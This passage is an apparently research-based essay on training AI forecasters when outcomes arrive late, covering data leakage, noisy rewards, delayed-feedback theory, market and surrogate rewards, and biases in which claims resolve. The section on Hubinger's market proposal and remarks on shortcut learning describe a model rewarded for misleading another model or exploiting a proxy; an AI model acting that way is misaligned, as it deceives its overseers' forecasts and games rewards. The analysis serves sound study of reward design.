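Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie suppose that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the outcome. The error is then multiplied by (1 − w), and the Brier score, which is the squared error, by (1 − w)². If the honest forecast is 0.6 and the bracket survives, the Brier score is 0.16. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to 1 raises it to 0.8 and cuts the score to 0.04, which is three-quarters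 of the possible improvement.

To measure the effect directly, they trained two copies of one model on news-style documents about 988 past questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the other's were the same but omitted them. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The total gain from training in the Polymarket study was 0.025, so a moderate amount of leakage could produce an equally large improvement with no increase in forecasting skill.

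They also tested commercial models for leakage and found signs of it in one, GPT-5.5. Relative to forecasts that two related models had made in real time, it did 0.078 better on questions that resolved just before its documented cutoff of December 2025 than on those that resolved just after. Only 60 questions fell on one side of that date. Five other models showed no significant leakage at the dates tested, but the tests could have missed small effects.

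### Pages and search results that give the answer away

Many forecasting systems search the web, and their developers use a date filter to exclude pages from after a cutoff date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on about 390 settled Metaculus questions. Google's filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and at least one that revealed the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages, and on a sample of 134 it gave the same grade as human reviewers about three-quarters of the time. Most of the disagreements were small.

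Some of the pages had changed since publication. For a question asked in 2021 about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that now lists launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer but whose "related articles" box mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Other pages showed the wrong date. A page can also reveal the answer by omission. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 without mentioning a war, the model can infer that there was no war by 2024.

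El Lahib and his co-authors then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no search results, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that contained major leaks. A developer who trusted the date filter would conclude from the 0.108 that search had made the model an excellent forecaster.

The order of search results can leak information as well. Suppose a company saves copies of web pages in February 2025 and lets its model read nothing else, but uses today's Google to rank them. If a supplier's brackets failed that summer, old pages about the supplier may now rank higher because many people have searched for it since. The model could then pick up a hint of the failure from the ranking, even though every page was written before it happened. El Lahib and colleagues mention this risk but did not measure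 it.

A safer approach is to search a frozen archive with software that has no access to later information. The OpenForesight team searched monthly snapshots of news sites with its own software and left out all articles from the last month before a question resolved, in case any had reported the outcome early. The remaining articles still improved forecasting accuracy by 9 to 18%, depending on the model.

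### How leakage affects training

Leakage does more harm in training than in a test, where it only inflates the score, because training changes the model. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question about a bracket, and in one of them it sees a link to a later recall notice and lowers its estimate of the bracket's chance of survival to 2%. The bracket did crack, so that attempt earns the highest reward, and training makes the model more likely to look for such clues. This won't help when the engineer later asks about a new bracket, because there will be no recall notice to find.

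Chandak and colleagues saw this kind of harm. They trained a model on 30,000 of their raw questions, many of which contained the answer in their wording, and it became worse at forecasting. When they trained it on 30,000 questions after removing these giveaways, it improved. A later version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, says that the raw questions teach the model shortcuts. Subtler leaks may do less damage than an answer stated in the question, but they are also harder for a developer to find.

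In the Polymarket study, the researchers used another model to check the news headlines for leaks, but only for the test questions. Some of the training headlines may therefore have revealed outcomes. This would not have inflated the test score, but it may have made the training less effective.

Training on outcomes can itself cause leakage, because the model may remember them. The Polymarket researchers showed their model each question only once, in date order. They found that if they repeated questions, the model "learns the future" and does badly on new ones. The order may matter less than the repetition, since the OpenForesight team found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

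### The longest claim that a backtest can cover

A backtest has to fit between the model's cutoff and the present. If the cutoff is T, today is N, and the model makes a claim at time t that resolves at time s, then:

T ≤ t < s ≤ N
so s − t ≤ N − T

With a one-year-old cutoff, the horizon can be at most one year, and horizons close to that limit give the firm little to train on. One-month claims can start at any time over eleven months, but eleven-month claims have to start within a single month. These long claims also cover almost the same period, so one harsh winter could affect all of them.

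Starting the claim before the cutoff doesn't solve this problem. If the firm asks about a bracket fitted two years ago, the training data of a model with a one-year-old cutoff may already cover the first year's storms and recalls, so the model would in effect be forecasting only one year.

The limit also moves with each new model. Chandak and colleagues point out that a fixed set of questions loses value when developers switch to models with later cutoffs, because those models may have been trained on the answers. A firm that replaces its model every year with one trained on almost current data can never backtest a two-year claim on its latest model.

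Little is known about how well AI systems forecast over longer periods. The Metaculus Cup, for example, lasts four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, although competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this rigorously. The OpenForesight team asked its model about events as far ahead as 2028, but could only check whether the answers were consistent with each other.

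For a ten-year claim, the firm could use a model trained only on text that is at least ten years old. It would probably have to train this model from scratch, and the model would have no information about the alloys, tests and failures of the past decade. Zhang and Stadie reject a similar idea for measuring leakage, because a model old enough to avoid leakage is too outdated to represent a current one. Documents without later information would also be harder to find. In the search-engine tests, about 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. To reward its current model for a ten-year claim, the firm has to save the attempt and wait ten years.

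## Assigning credit across a long delay

The inspector's finding on a saved attempt is a single yes or no, and it is hard to learn from for three reasons. A bracket can survive despite a poor forecast, so the finding is noisy evidence of how well the model judged. The model also reached its forecast through thousands of words of reasoning and searching, and the finding doesn't show which of them helped. And by the time the finding arrives, the firm has probably retrained or replaced the model, so the finding concerns an attempt that the current model might not make.

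### How many outcomes it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Suppose each of the firm's brackets has a probability p of surviving. One model reports p and a rival reports p + d. After each inspection, the honest model's lead is the rival's Brier score minus its own. With y = 1 for a survival and 0 for a crack:

lead = (p + d − y)² − (p − y)²
= d² + 2d(p − y)

The last term averages zero because y averages p, so the average lead is d². The lead's standard deviation is 2d√(p(1 − p)). If p is 0.7 and the rival reports 0.8, the average lead is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.092, so luck typically affects the lead on a single bracket about nine times as much as the difference in skill does.

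Over n independent brackets, the total lead averages nd², while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of n. The average is twice the standard deviation (two standard errors) when:

nd² = 2 × 2d√(np(1 − p))
n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

With that many brackets, the honest model comes out ahead about 98% of the time.

| True probability of survival | Rival's report | Independent outcomes needed |
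|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | about 340 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | about 1,340 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | about 1,600 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | about 16,000 |

Halving the rival's error quadruples the number of outcomes needed. The reports of 0.75 and 0.85 in the earlier four-report example were easier to separate, because 0.85 is three times as far from the true 0.7 as 0.75 is. The last two rows matter to a firm that worries about rare failures. If one model predicts that one bracket in a thousand will fail and another predicts two, the firm needs about 16,000 brackets to learn which is right.

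The formula does not include the horizon, so claims about the next two years need just as many outcomes as claims about tomorrow. But a long delay makes that many outcomes harder to collect. A firm that fits one bracket a week takes six and a half years to make 340 claims, then waits two more years for the last result. It could fit all 340 at once, but their outcomes would not be independent because the brackets would go through the same two winters.

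Correlation between outcomes can greatly increase the number of claims needed. If claims come in groups of m, and any two outcomes in a group have a correlation of ρ, then n claims provide only as much evidence as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, at least when the rival makes the same error on all of them. With 20 brackets on each offshore platform and a correlation of 0.1, the firm needs about 975 brackets instead of 340. If every pair of its brackets has that correlation because the same weather hits them all, then no number of brackets can provide more evidence than ten independent ones.

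Asking about the same bracket again does not help much either. Ye and colleagues have their model forecast each question on several dates before it resolves, and they score every forecast against its eventual outcome. The scoring stays proper, but if the model makes ten forecasts about one bracket, the same luck affects all ten scores.

In *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, an essay written after his thesis, Levy argues that trainers already know how to handle this noise, which he calls "a solved problem". A language model learning to predict the next word of a text is sometimes penalized for an excellent forecast because the writer made a typo. Trainers begin with large adjustments and gradually make them smaller, so that the late ones average out.

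Averaging works only with enough outcomes, and the firm has a few hundred brackets, whereas a language model learns from trillions of words. In the thesis, Levy trained a model twice on randomly drawn outcomes, changing only the draws. One run ended close to the model trained on the true probabilities, and the other ended close to the model rewarded only for formatting. He concluded that knowing the true probabilities makes training faster by orders of magnitude.

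### At most one bit per outcome

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) measures in bits how little a model can learn from each attempt. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token can give it up to 16 bits early on, and about 3 bits for most of training. An attempt graded only as pass or fail gives it at most one bit, however long the attempt was.

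Ord assumed roughly 10,000 tokens for an attempt at a hard reasoning problem, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. One bit is also the best case, because a more predictable result carries less information. Inspecting a bracket with a 70% chance of surviving gives 0.88 bits on average, and inspecting one with a 99% chance gives 0.08.

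The Brier score gives no more information about the outcome than a yes or no, even though it can take any value between 0 and 1. The rest of its detail comes from the probability the model reported.

A better question can yield more information. Ord notes that scoring partial success would raise the limit on information per attempt, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits. Levy recommends asking when something will happen instead of whether it will happen by a certain date. If a bracket has cracked and each of the 24 months was equally likely, learning the month it cracked gives 4.6 bits.

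These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and they count all information equally. Ord points out that whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to doing it better, while much of the text on the internet is of little use to anyone. His figures also describe information per unit of computing, which is the same for a backtest as for a live claim, but a live claim takes more calendar time to verify. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out how slowly a model would improve if each project it trained on took a month and yielded a single bit. A developer can run thousands of such projects at once, so the total information may be much larger, but each round still takes a month.

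### Which step deserves the credit

Standard GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same advantage. If the model misreads a table of laboratory results but still reports a 0.85 probability that the bracket will survive, and it does, training reinforces the misreading along with everything else in the attempt. Over many claims, these errors in assigning credit cancel out because careful reading appears more often in the attempts that score well. Longer attempts require more claims for this to happen because they contain more irrelevant steps that are rewarded by accident.

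Ye and colleagues divide a forecasting model's shortfall into two parts, one from failing to find useful information and the other from reporting the wrong probability given what it found. A single outcome doesn't show which part caused a bad forecast. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, rewarding a model on one realised outcome can also teach it to produce reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

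Researchers worked on this problem in games and simulated environments before language models. One approach, return decomposition, splits the final reward among the steps that led to it. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a separate network on complete attempts to predict the final reward. The method then measures how much each step contributed to the prediction. If the predicted reward jumps when a player picks up a key, that step gets the credit immediately, even though the key opens a door much later.

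In one set of tests, averaged over 100 trials, RUDDER's learning time rose only from about 3,500 to 3,900 as the delay increased from 10 to 50. The learning time of a method that waited for the final reward rose from about 10,900 to 73,200. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later variants, including one that divides the reward equally among all the steps.

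These results come from tasks that a program can repeat thousands of times. RUDDER's network needs many finished attempts to learn which steps matter, so a firm with few finished brackets can't train it well. A badly trained network credits the wrong steps. If the shares still add up to the true reward and the training algorithm maximises their total, these mistakes slow learning but don't change which behaviour scores best overall. If the firm drops the final inspection and uses only the predicted shares, the model learns the network's mistakes.

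### Training a model on its predecessor's attempts

Reinforcement learning is simplest when a model learns from attempts made by its current version. After a two-year delay, the saved attempts come from an older version, and their outcomes show how well that version's behavior worked. Trainers call such data stale or off-policy.

The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each attempt's contribution by the probability that the current model would make that attempt, divided by the probability that the old model would. Suppose the old model reported 0.9 in half its attempts and 0.6 in the other half, and the bracket cracked. The rewards are −0.81 and −0.36, which average −0.585. The current model would report 0.9 only 10% of the time, so those attempts get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the attempts that reported 0.6 get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average is −0.405, which is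 what the current model would have received on average.

The correction becomes unreliable for long attempts, because the weight of an attempt is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the current model is 0.1% more likely to choose each of 10,000 tokens, the whole attempt gets a weight of about 22,000. A few attempts with huge weights then dominate the average, and a thousand saved attempts may provide no more information than two or three fresh ones. Trainers can cap the weights, but then the average no longer describes the current model. No weight can make up for attempts that the old model would never have made, such as ones that use a crack simulator the firm bought last year.

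The firm can instead throw away the old attempts and keep the question, the documents the old model had, and the inspector's finding. The current model then makes new attempts from the same documents, and the firm scores them at once. This is a backtest on documents the firm froze itself, so search results can't reveal the outcome. The current model's training data might still reveal it, especially if the claim concerns a public event. For such claims, the firm has to choose between using the old attempts and using new ones that may be based on the outcome itself.

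### What theory says about learning with delay

Theorists of online learning study a learner that makes one prediction after another and gets feedback on each. They measure its regret, which is the total reward the best fixed strategy would have earned minus what the learner earned. If average regret per prediction falls to zero, the learner eventually does about as well as that strategy.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay adds to regret in two settings. In the adversarial setting, the guarantee has to hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent arranged to mislead the learner. Their method here runs several copies of an ordinary learner. Each copy makes a prediction and then waits for the result before it makes another, and the method adds a new copy whenever all the others are waiting. If an ordinary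 learner's regret over n predictions is at most f(n), and at most G predictions are ever waiting for a result, then:

regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) × f(n/(G + 1))

For many learners, f grows like √n, so delay multiplies the bound by √(G + 1). If the firm makes one claim a day with a two-year horizon, about 730 claims are waiting at any time, and the bound is 27 times as high as without the delay.

In the stochastic setting, outcomes are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, and the delay only adds to regret. While the learner waits, it may keep choosing worse options, but it chooses each one at most about G extra times, and the added regret doesn't keep growing with the number of claims. Joulani and colleagues did not prove that these increases in regret are unavoidable, though earlier work had matching lower bounds for the case in which the learner is told how every option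 would have done.

The delays need no upper limit as long as the average delay is finite. But the adversarial bound holds only if the delays don't depend on the learner's predictions, and the stochastic bound only if they don't depend on the outcomes. The delay for brackets does depend on the outcome. A cracked bracket may come back from sea after three months, but a bracket can't count as a survivor until two years have passed. After one year, the only resolved claims are about brackets that cracked, and a model trained on them would learn that all brackets crack. The firm can avoid this by holding back the results for all brackets fitted in the same month until the last one resolves.

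Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied delays that grow without limit. They wanted to predict the results of computations too large to run. In one of their examples, forecasters predict a series of fair coin flips, the first once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and see each result only after making all their predictions about it. The best report is always 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 per prediction under the Brier score. A gambler who always reports 1 has a loss of either 0 or 1 per prediction.

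The latest coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far. Whenever it lands heads, the gambler's total loss is at most a tenth of the maximum, while the honest forecaster's is a quarter, so the gambler takes the lead regardless of its earlier losses. When a coin lands tails, a second gambler who always reports 0 takes the lead. These swings never shrink, and no forecaster can guarantee that its average regret against both gamblers will fall to zero. This is the most extreme form of the problem of correlated brackets, since a hundred predictions about one coin count as only one outcome. Garrabrant and colleagues considered giving later predictions less weight, but any fixed schedule of weights fails on a sequence in which the number of repeats grows faster.

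Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a series of predictions in which each was made after the previous one's outcome was known. This stops the gambler from betting many times on a single coin. If one of the forecasters makes the best possible use of what is known, and everything it predicts is eventually revealed, EvOp's predictions become as good as that forecaster's. EvOp offers no such guarantee if even the best forecaster available falls short of that standard. The researchers say EvOp is not a practical algorithm and that even calling their bounds on its speed "weak" is an understatement. Applied to two-year brackets, EvOp's rule would count one claim every two years, so 340 outcomes would take 680 years. The firm can go faster only if it assumes that brackets fitted at the same time fail more or less independently.

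### Learning from the next prediction

Much can be learned about a bracket before the two years are up. An engineer may inspect it after six months and find some pitting, and the model can then make a new forecast. Temporal-difference learning uses the new forecast to correct the old one. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal results about such methods. In its example, a weatherman predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The usual approach compares every prediction with Saturday's weather, while a temporal-difference method compares Monday's prediction with Tuesday's.

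In the simplest version, the trainer moves each prediction part of the way towards the next one:

new prediction = old prediction + α × (next prediction − old prediction)

The number α sets the step size. Suppose α is 0.1 and the model gives the bracket a 70% chance of surviving when it is fitted, 50% after six months and 60% after a year. The bracket then survives.

| Time of prediction | Prediction | What comes next | After a temporal-difference update | After an update towards the outcome |
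|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Six months | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| One year | 0.60 | 1 (survived) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two methods move the first prediction in opposite directions. The temporal-difference update lowers it from 0.70 in response to the pitting, and can do so after six months instead of two years. It also splits the total error by period into differences of −0.20, +0.10 and +0.40, which add up to 0.30, the gap between the first prediction and the outcome. The final +0.40 concerns only what happened in the second year, so the first prediction gets no credit or blame for it.

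Sutton proved that these methods converge on the right predictions in special cases. He also argued that for most real-world prediction problems they need less memory and computation than conventional methods and predict more accurately.

The benefit depends on the later prediction being better than the earlier one. If the model always overreacts to pitting and reports 0.50 when the true chance is 0.65, its first predictions will be too low as well. Real outcomes correct the one-year predictions first, then the six-month ones, and finally the predictions at fitting. If the firm never waits for real outcomes, nothing corrects the error. A model that reports 0.7 on every date, whatever the engineer finds, has no temporal-difference error until the final inspection. Rewarding it only for agreeing with its own later forecasts would therefore teach it to ignore new findings.

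### Rewarding agreement with a market

A market price comes from people other than the model, so the model can't earn a reward just by being consistent. If the price equals the true probability, scoring claims against it also removes the luck in how events turn out. The trainer can then tell from one claim that 0.8 is a worse estimate than 0.7. With outcomes, this would take about 340 claims.

Levy trained small models to match the prices of the 512 Polymarket markets with the most trading. He scored them with negative cross-entropy, a version of the log score that uses the market price in place of the outcome. Scores closer to zero are better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from −1.66 to −0.42, ahead of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at −0.62. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored about the same after training, and Levy thought the short news summaries that all the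 models read were limiting them. These scores measure agreement with the market and don't show that the models got better at predicting events.

The model learns to reproduce any error in the price. If traders put the bracket's chance at 0.75 when it is really 0.7, the best-scoring report is 0.75, and scoring more claims won't change that. The luck in real outcomes does average out over many claims. With 84 independent brackets of the same kind, the standard error of the observed survival rate is 0.05, so with more than 84, the outcomes are a better guide than a price that is off by 0.05. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* lists thin trading, herding and traders' own mistakes as reasons a price might be wrong.

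*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on market predictions will struggle to beat the market, and recommends training on both market predictions and outcomes. It describes an earlier method that combined the two by accepting a range of forecasts. For example, if the market prediction was 60% and the event happened, any forecast between 60% and 75% counted as correct.

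Such a rule can reward a wrong answer. Suppose the market price is 60%, the true chance is 55%, and the trainer also accepts forecasts somewhat below 60% when the event doesn't happen. Because the event is more likely than not, a forecast somewhat above 60% counts as correct more often than one somewhat below it, even though 60% is already too high.

A safer combination keeps a proper score for the outcome and adds a penalty for departing from the market price. If the model's loss is the squared distance from the outcome plus the squared distance from the price, its best report lies halfway between the true probability and the price, so it is off by half of the market's error. The trainer can reduce the penalty as outcomes accumulate.

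Levy later gave up training on prices because the training generalised poorly to other kinds of question. He suspects that people write so much online about heavily traded questions that the model learns to look for someone else's forecast instead of reasoning. In the thesis experiments, 8 of the 1,024 news summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it. That is too few to explain the results, but it shows how a model could come across the answer. Nobody trades on the firm's brackets, so it has no prices to train on in the first place.

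### Surrogate indices

Economists often want to know a policy's long-term effect before it can be observed. They can predict it from short-term measurements called surrogates. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into a single prediction of the long-term outcome.

The firm could do the same with crack length and corrosion depth after six months. It needs records of these measurements for old brackets and of whether each one lasted two years. It uses them to estimate the surrogate index, μ(s) = E[Y | S = s], which is the share of brackets with measurements s that survived two years. It then fits brackets made of a new alloy to some pumps and brackets made of the usual alloy to others, measures both groups after six months, and compares their average μ. The difference is the new alloy's estimated effect on two-year survival.

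Athey and colleagues show that this estimate is right under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: which pumps got the new alloy has nothing to do with how long their brackets would have lasted anyway, allowing for what the firm knew beforehand. Assigning the alloys at random ensures this.
- Surrogacy: the alloy affects two-year survival only through the six-month measurements.
- Comparability: brackets with the same measurements have the same chance of survival in the old records as in the new trial.

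The firm cannot test surrogacy until it has two-year results for the new alloy. If the alloy slowly turns brittle without any visible sign at six months, the index will not detect it.

Athey and her co-authors tested the method on a California job-training programme that had run at four sites and tracked people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from employment, earnings and welfare records for the first six quarters, using data from the other three sites to learn how early records relate to long-term results. The estimates came close to the programme's actual long-term effects on employment, and the standard errors were 35% smaller than if they had used the real outcomes. Matching that precision with the real outcomes would have required about 2.4 times as many people. The index is more precise because it leaves out chance events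 in the later years, just as an accurate market price does.

Technology companies face the same problem thousands of times a year. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The experts mostly agreed that changes that help in the short run rarely do harm in the long run. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the two-week results would have led to the same decision as the two-month results.

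The exceptions should worry anyone who wants to use a surrogate as a reward. Facebook turned off some quality filters, including the one for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, several methods that estimated long-term effects from non-experimental data were biased, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

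Hidden common causes can produce such errors. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the index can overstate the benefit, or even predict a gain where there is a loss, if something unmeasured affects both short-term and long-term results. For instance, people with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to stay for years. An index built on such records would wrongly predict that a trick to get more clicks this week will also keep people for years.

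Reversals may be rare because the companies were testing changes that people had proposed for sensible reasons. Reinforcement learning searches for anything that raises the reward, so it would tend to find the exceptions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) offers some reassurance. A customer-targeting policy trained on short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing, while one trained on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue did. But choosing which customers to target leaves far less room for exploiting the index than designing a bracket or writing an argument for it. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even for learning which surrogates to trust.

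### Hubinger on science and markets

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has compared training AI systems with the ways people make new discoveries. Experiments and practical results correspond to rewarding outcomes. He considers them essential but not sufficient, because some fields progress without new experiments and because people who care only about results may keep their discoveries to themselves. Peer review corresponds to rewarding what a judge approves of, and he is sceptical of it because it has led whole fields to publish impressive findings that other researchers could not reproduce.

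He is more interested in markets, where an inventor who persuades investors that an idea will work gets money long before anyone knows whether it does. Because the investors' returns still depend on the eventual outcome, he sees the market as providing an early signal of that outcome. The equivalent for AI would be to train one model to forecast outcomes, then reward a second model for ideas that change the first model's forecasts.

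A contract could pay a dollar if the bracket survives. A trader buys it for 50 cents, shows the engineers a new corrosion test, and a week later sells the contract for 70 cents. The trader has earned 20 cents without waiting for the inspection. The buyer now has to wait, and will lose 70 cents if the bracket cracks, so the buyer has a good reason to check the corrosion test before buying.

In Hubinger's version for AI, the forecasting model takes the buyer's place. Only its training on outcomes leads it to check the test. If that training covered only claims that resolve within a month, the forecaster may be easy to mislead about what happens in two years, and the other model will be rewarded for misleading it. When the bracket cracks, the firm can correct the forecaster, but by then two years of rewards have made the other model better at producing misleading arguments.

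## Which claims resolve, and what they teach about the rest

A model trained on outcomes learns only from claims whose outcomes someone recorded. If a firm makes 10,000 claims about its brackets, some will be too vague to settle, some will concern brackets that nobody inspects, and some will still be open when the firm trains the model. The claims that drop out usually differ from the rest, so rewards from the remaining claims can teach the model something false about the missing ones. If they didn't differ, the firm would lose only time and money.

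### How claims drop out

Many claims are worded too vaguely to resolve. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that this was often true of old long-range forecasts. Others were clear enough to check, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. But even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if the data are secret, untrustworthy or missing. Open Philanthropy notes that this is especially common over long periods, because an agency that measures something reliably today may have stopped by the deadline.

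The table shows how many questions Chandak and colleagues lost while building OpenForesight, their training set of questions written from news articles.

| Step | Questions left | Questions removed |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes three questions per article | 744,963 | |
| Keep valid questions | 295,274 | 449,689 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 | 138,014 |
| Rewrite or remove questions that give away the answer | 150,500 | 6,760 |
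| Keep short answers that are not numbers | 62,279 | 88,221 |
| Keep questions that resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 | 10,096 |

Only 7% of the questions remained after filtering. About two-thirds of those removed failed the validity check, most often because the article did not clearly establish the proposed answer, even though the model had the article when it wrote the questions. A firm that has to word its claims before the outcome is known may find it even harder to write claims that the eventual evidence will clearly settle.

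The remaining questions are an unrepresentative sample of future events. About 65% of the answers are names of people or places. Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplied three-quarters of the articles, and many leading news organisations, including Reuters and the Associated Press, do not allow the archive to copy their pages. A claim about how many millimetres a crack will grow would be excluded, because no newspaper would report the result and the answer is a number.

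FutureWorld, which trains models on daily forecasts, discards questions whose outcomes it cannot retrieve at the scheduled time. Over five days, it discarded an average of 35.65% of questions, or about 178 a day at 500 questions a day. Some websites published their results late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes useful training data, since some of the answers would have appeared within days. For their benchmark, they wait an extra day before looking up the answers.

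Discarding these questions can also bias the training. Suppose a question asks whether a company will publish its accounts by Tuesday. If the company is late, the right answer is no, but a program that looks for the accounts finds nothing and may record the question as unresolved. If 40% of the retrieved outcomes were yes, the share of yes outcomes among all the questions could be from 26% to 61%, depending on how the missing third turned out.

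Recorded outcomes can be wrong, too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates of 1 to 5% for an earlier system that settled questions with a search tool. Such errors matter most for rare events. Suppose a bracket has a 0.1% chance of cracking, and the resolver records the wrong result 2% of the time, whether or not the bracket cracks. About 2.1% of the records will then show a crack, so a proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting 2.1%, about 20 times the true chance.

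### Cracks arrive before survivals

Even if the resolver never makes a mistake or loses a record, the date of the audit can distort the results. Suppose that for each new bracket, the firm claims it will crack within five years. Each intact bracket has a 10% chance of cracking in the coming year. The firm fits 1,000 brackets at the start of each of five years and audits all 5,000 claims at the end of the fifth. A claim comes true as soon as its bracket cracks, but it can't be proved false until the bracket has lasted five years.

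| Claims made at the start of | Resolved true | Resolved false | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 410 | 590 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 344 | 0 | 656 |
| Year 3 | 271 | 0 | 729 |
| Year 4 | 190 | 0 | 810 |
| Year 5 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Total | 1,315 | 590 | 3,095 |

Of the 1,905 resolved claims, 69% are true. The real chance that a bracket cracks within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

A proper scoring rule doesn't help here. If the firm scores only the resolved claims and the model can't tell the brackets apart, it earns the most reward by reporting 69%. Once all 5,000 claims have resolved, a model that always reports 69% will have a Brier score about 0.08 worse than one that always reports 41%. That difference is larger than the improvement from training in either Lightning Rod study.

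The bias remains if the claim is reworded as "this bracket will survive five years." A crack proves this claim false before the five years are up, so only 31% of the resolved claims are true, even though 59% of brackets actually survive. With either wording, the model overestimates the chance of a crack.

Running the programme for longer helps only slowly. If the firm keeps fitting 1,000 brackets a year and audits after ten years, 49% of the resolved claims will be true. After twenty years the figure is still 44%.

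### A visitor from 2035

The dates can also give away individual answers. Paleka and his co-authors imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks someone today to predict whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because if nobody had found any by 2035, the question would still be open and the visitor could not grade the prediction.

Their real examples work the same way. In 2021, it was an open question whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if a backtest run in 2025 includes the question with a known answer, that answer must be no. A dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024 might include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could only have resolved that early if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues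 could be answered without forecasting because they had resolved early in this way. The same was true of at least 10% of the questions in a dataset by Tao and colleagues.

In the bracket example, the problem affects nearly half of the resolved claims. All 905 resolved claims from years 2 to 5 are true, so a model given the dates can earn perfect scores on them in training by learning that recent claims come true. When the engineer later asks about a bracket she is fitting today, her claim is as recent as possible, so the model may predict that the bracket is certain to crack. The model infers the outcome from the question's presence in the dataset, not from any document, so frozen archives and date filters can't prevent this.

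Writing questions from news articles creates a similar problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a model can guess that the answer is yes. Paleka and his co-authors estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way, though they call this a subjective judgement.

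The researchers tested for such shortcuts by training a small language model from 2021 on the wording of the questions alone. It chose the right answer up to 80% of the time on four-option questions from the Dai dataset, where guessing would score 25%. When they generated new questions with a more recent model and better instructions, it still scored 55%. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 55% on those from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, a similar site.

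News-based questions can also miss whole groups of outcomes. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so a question-writing model is unlikely to ask about its revenue for late 2025. A forecaster in 2024 could have asked, and the right answer would have been zero. Some researchers add altered versions of their questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that many questions remained too specific. To avoid early resolutions, they recommend keeping only questions for which the tester could have checked every possible answer by the time of the test. For the brackets, this means using only the claims from year 1.

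### Outcomes that depend on a decision

Some outcomes exist only because someone made a particular choice. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call this *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrate it with bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for a hearing. Judges try to release those most likely to return, so the recorded outcomes do not come from a random sample of defendants.

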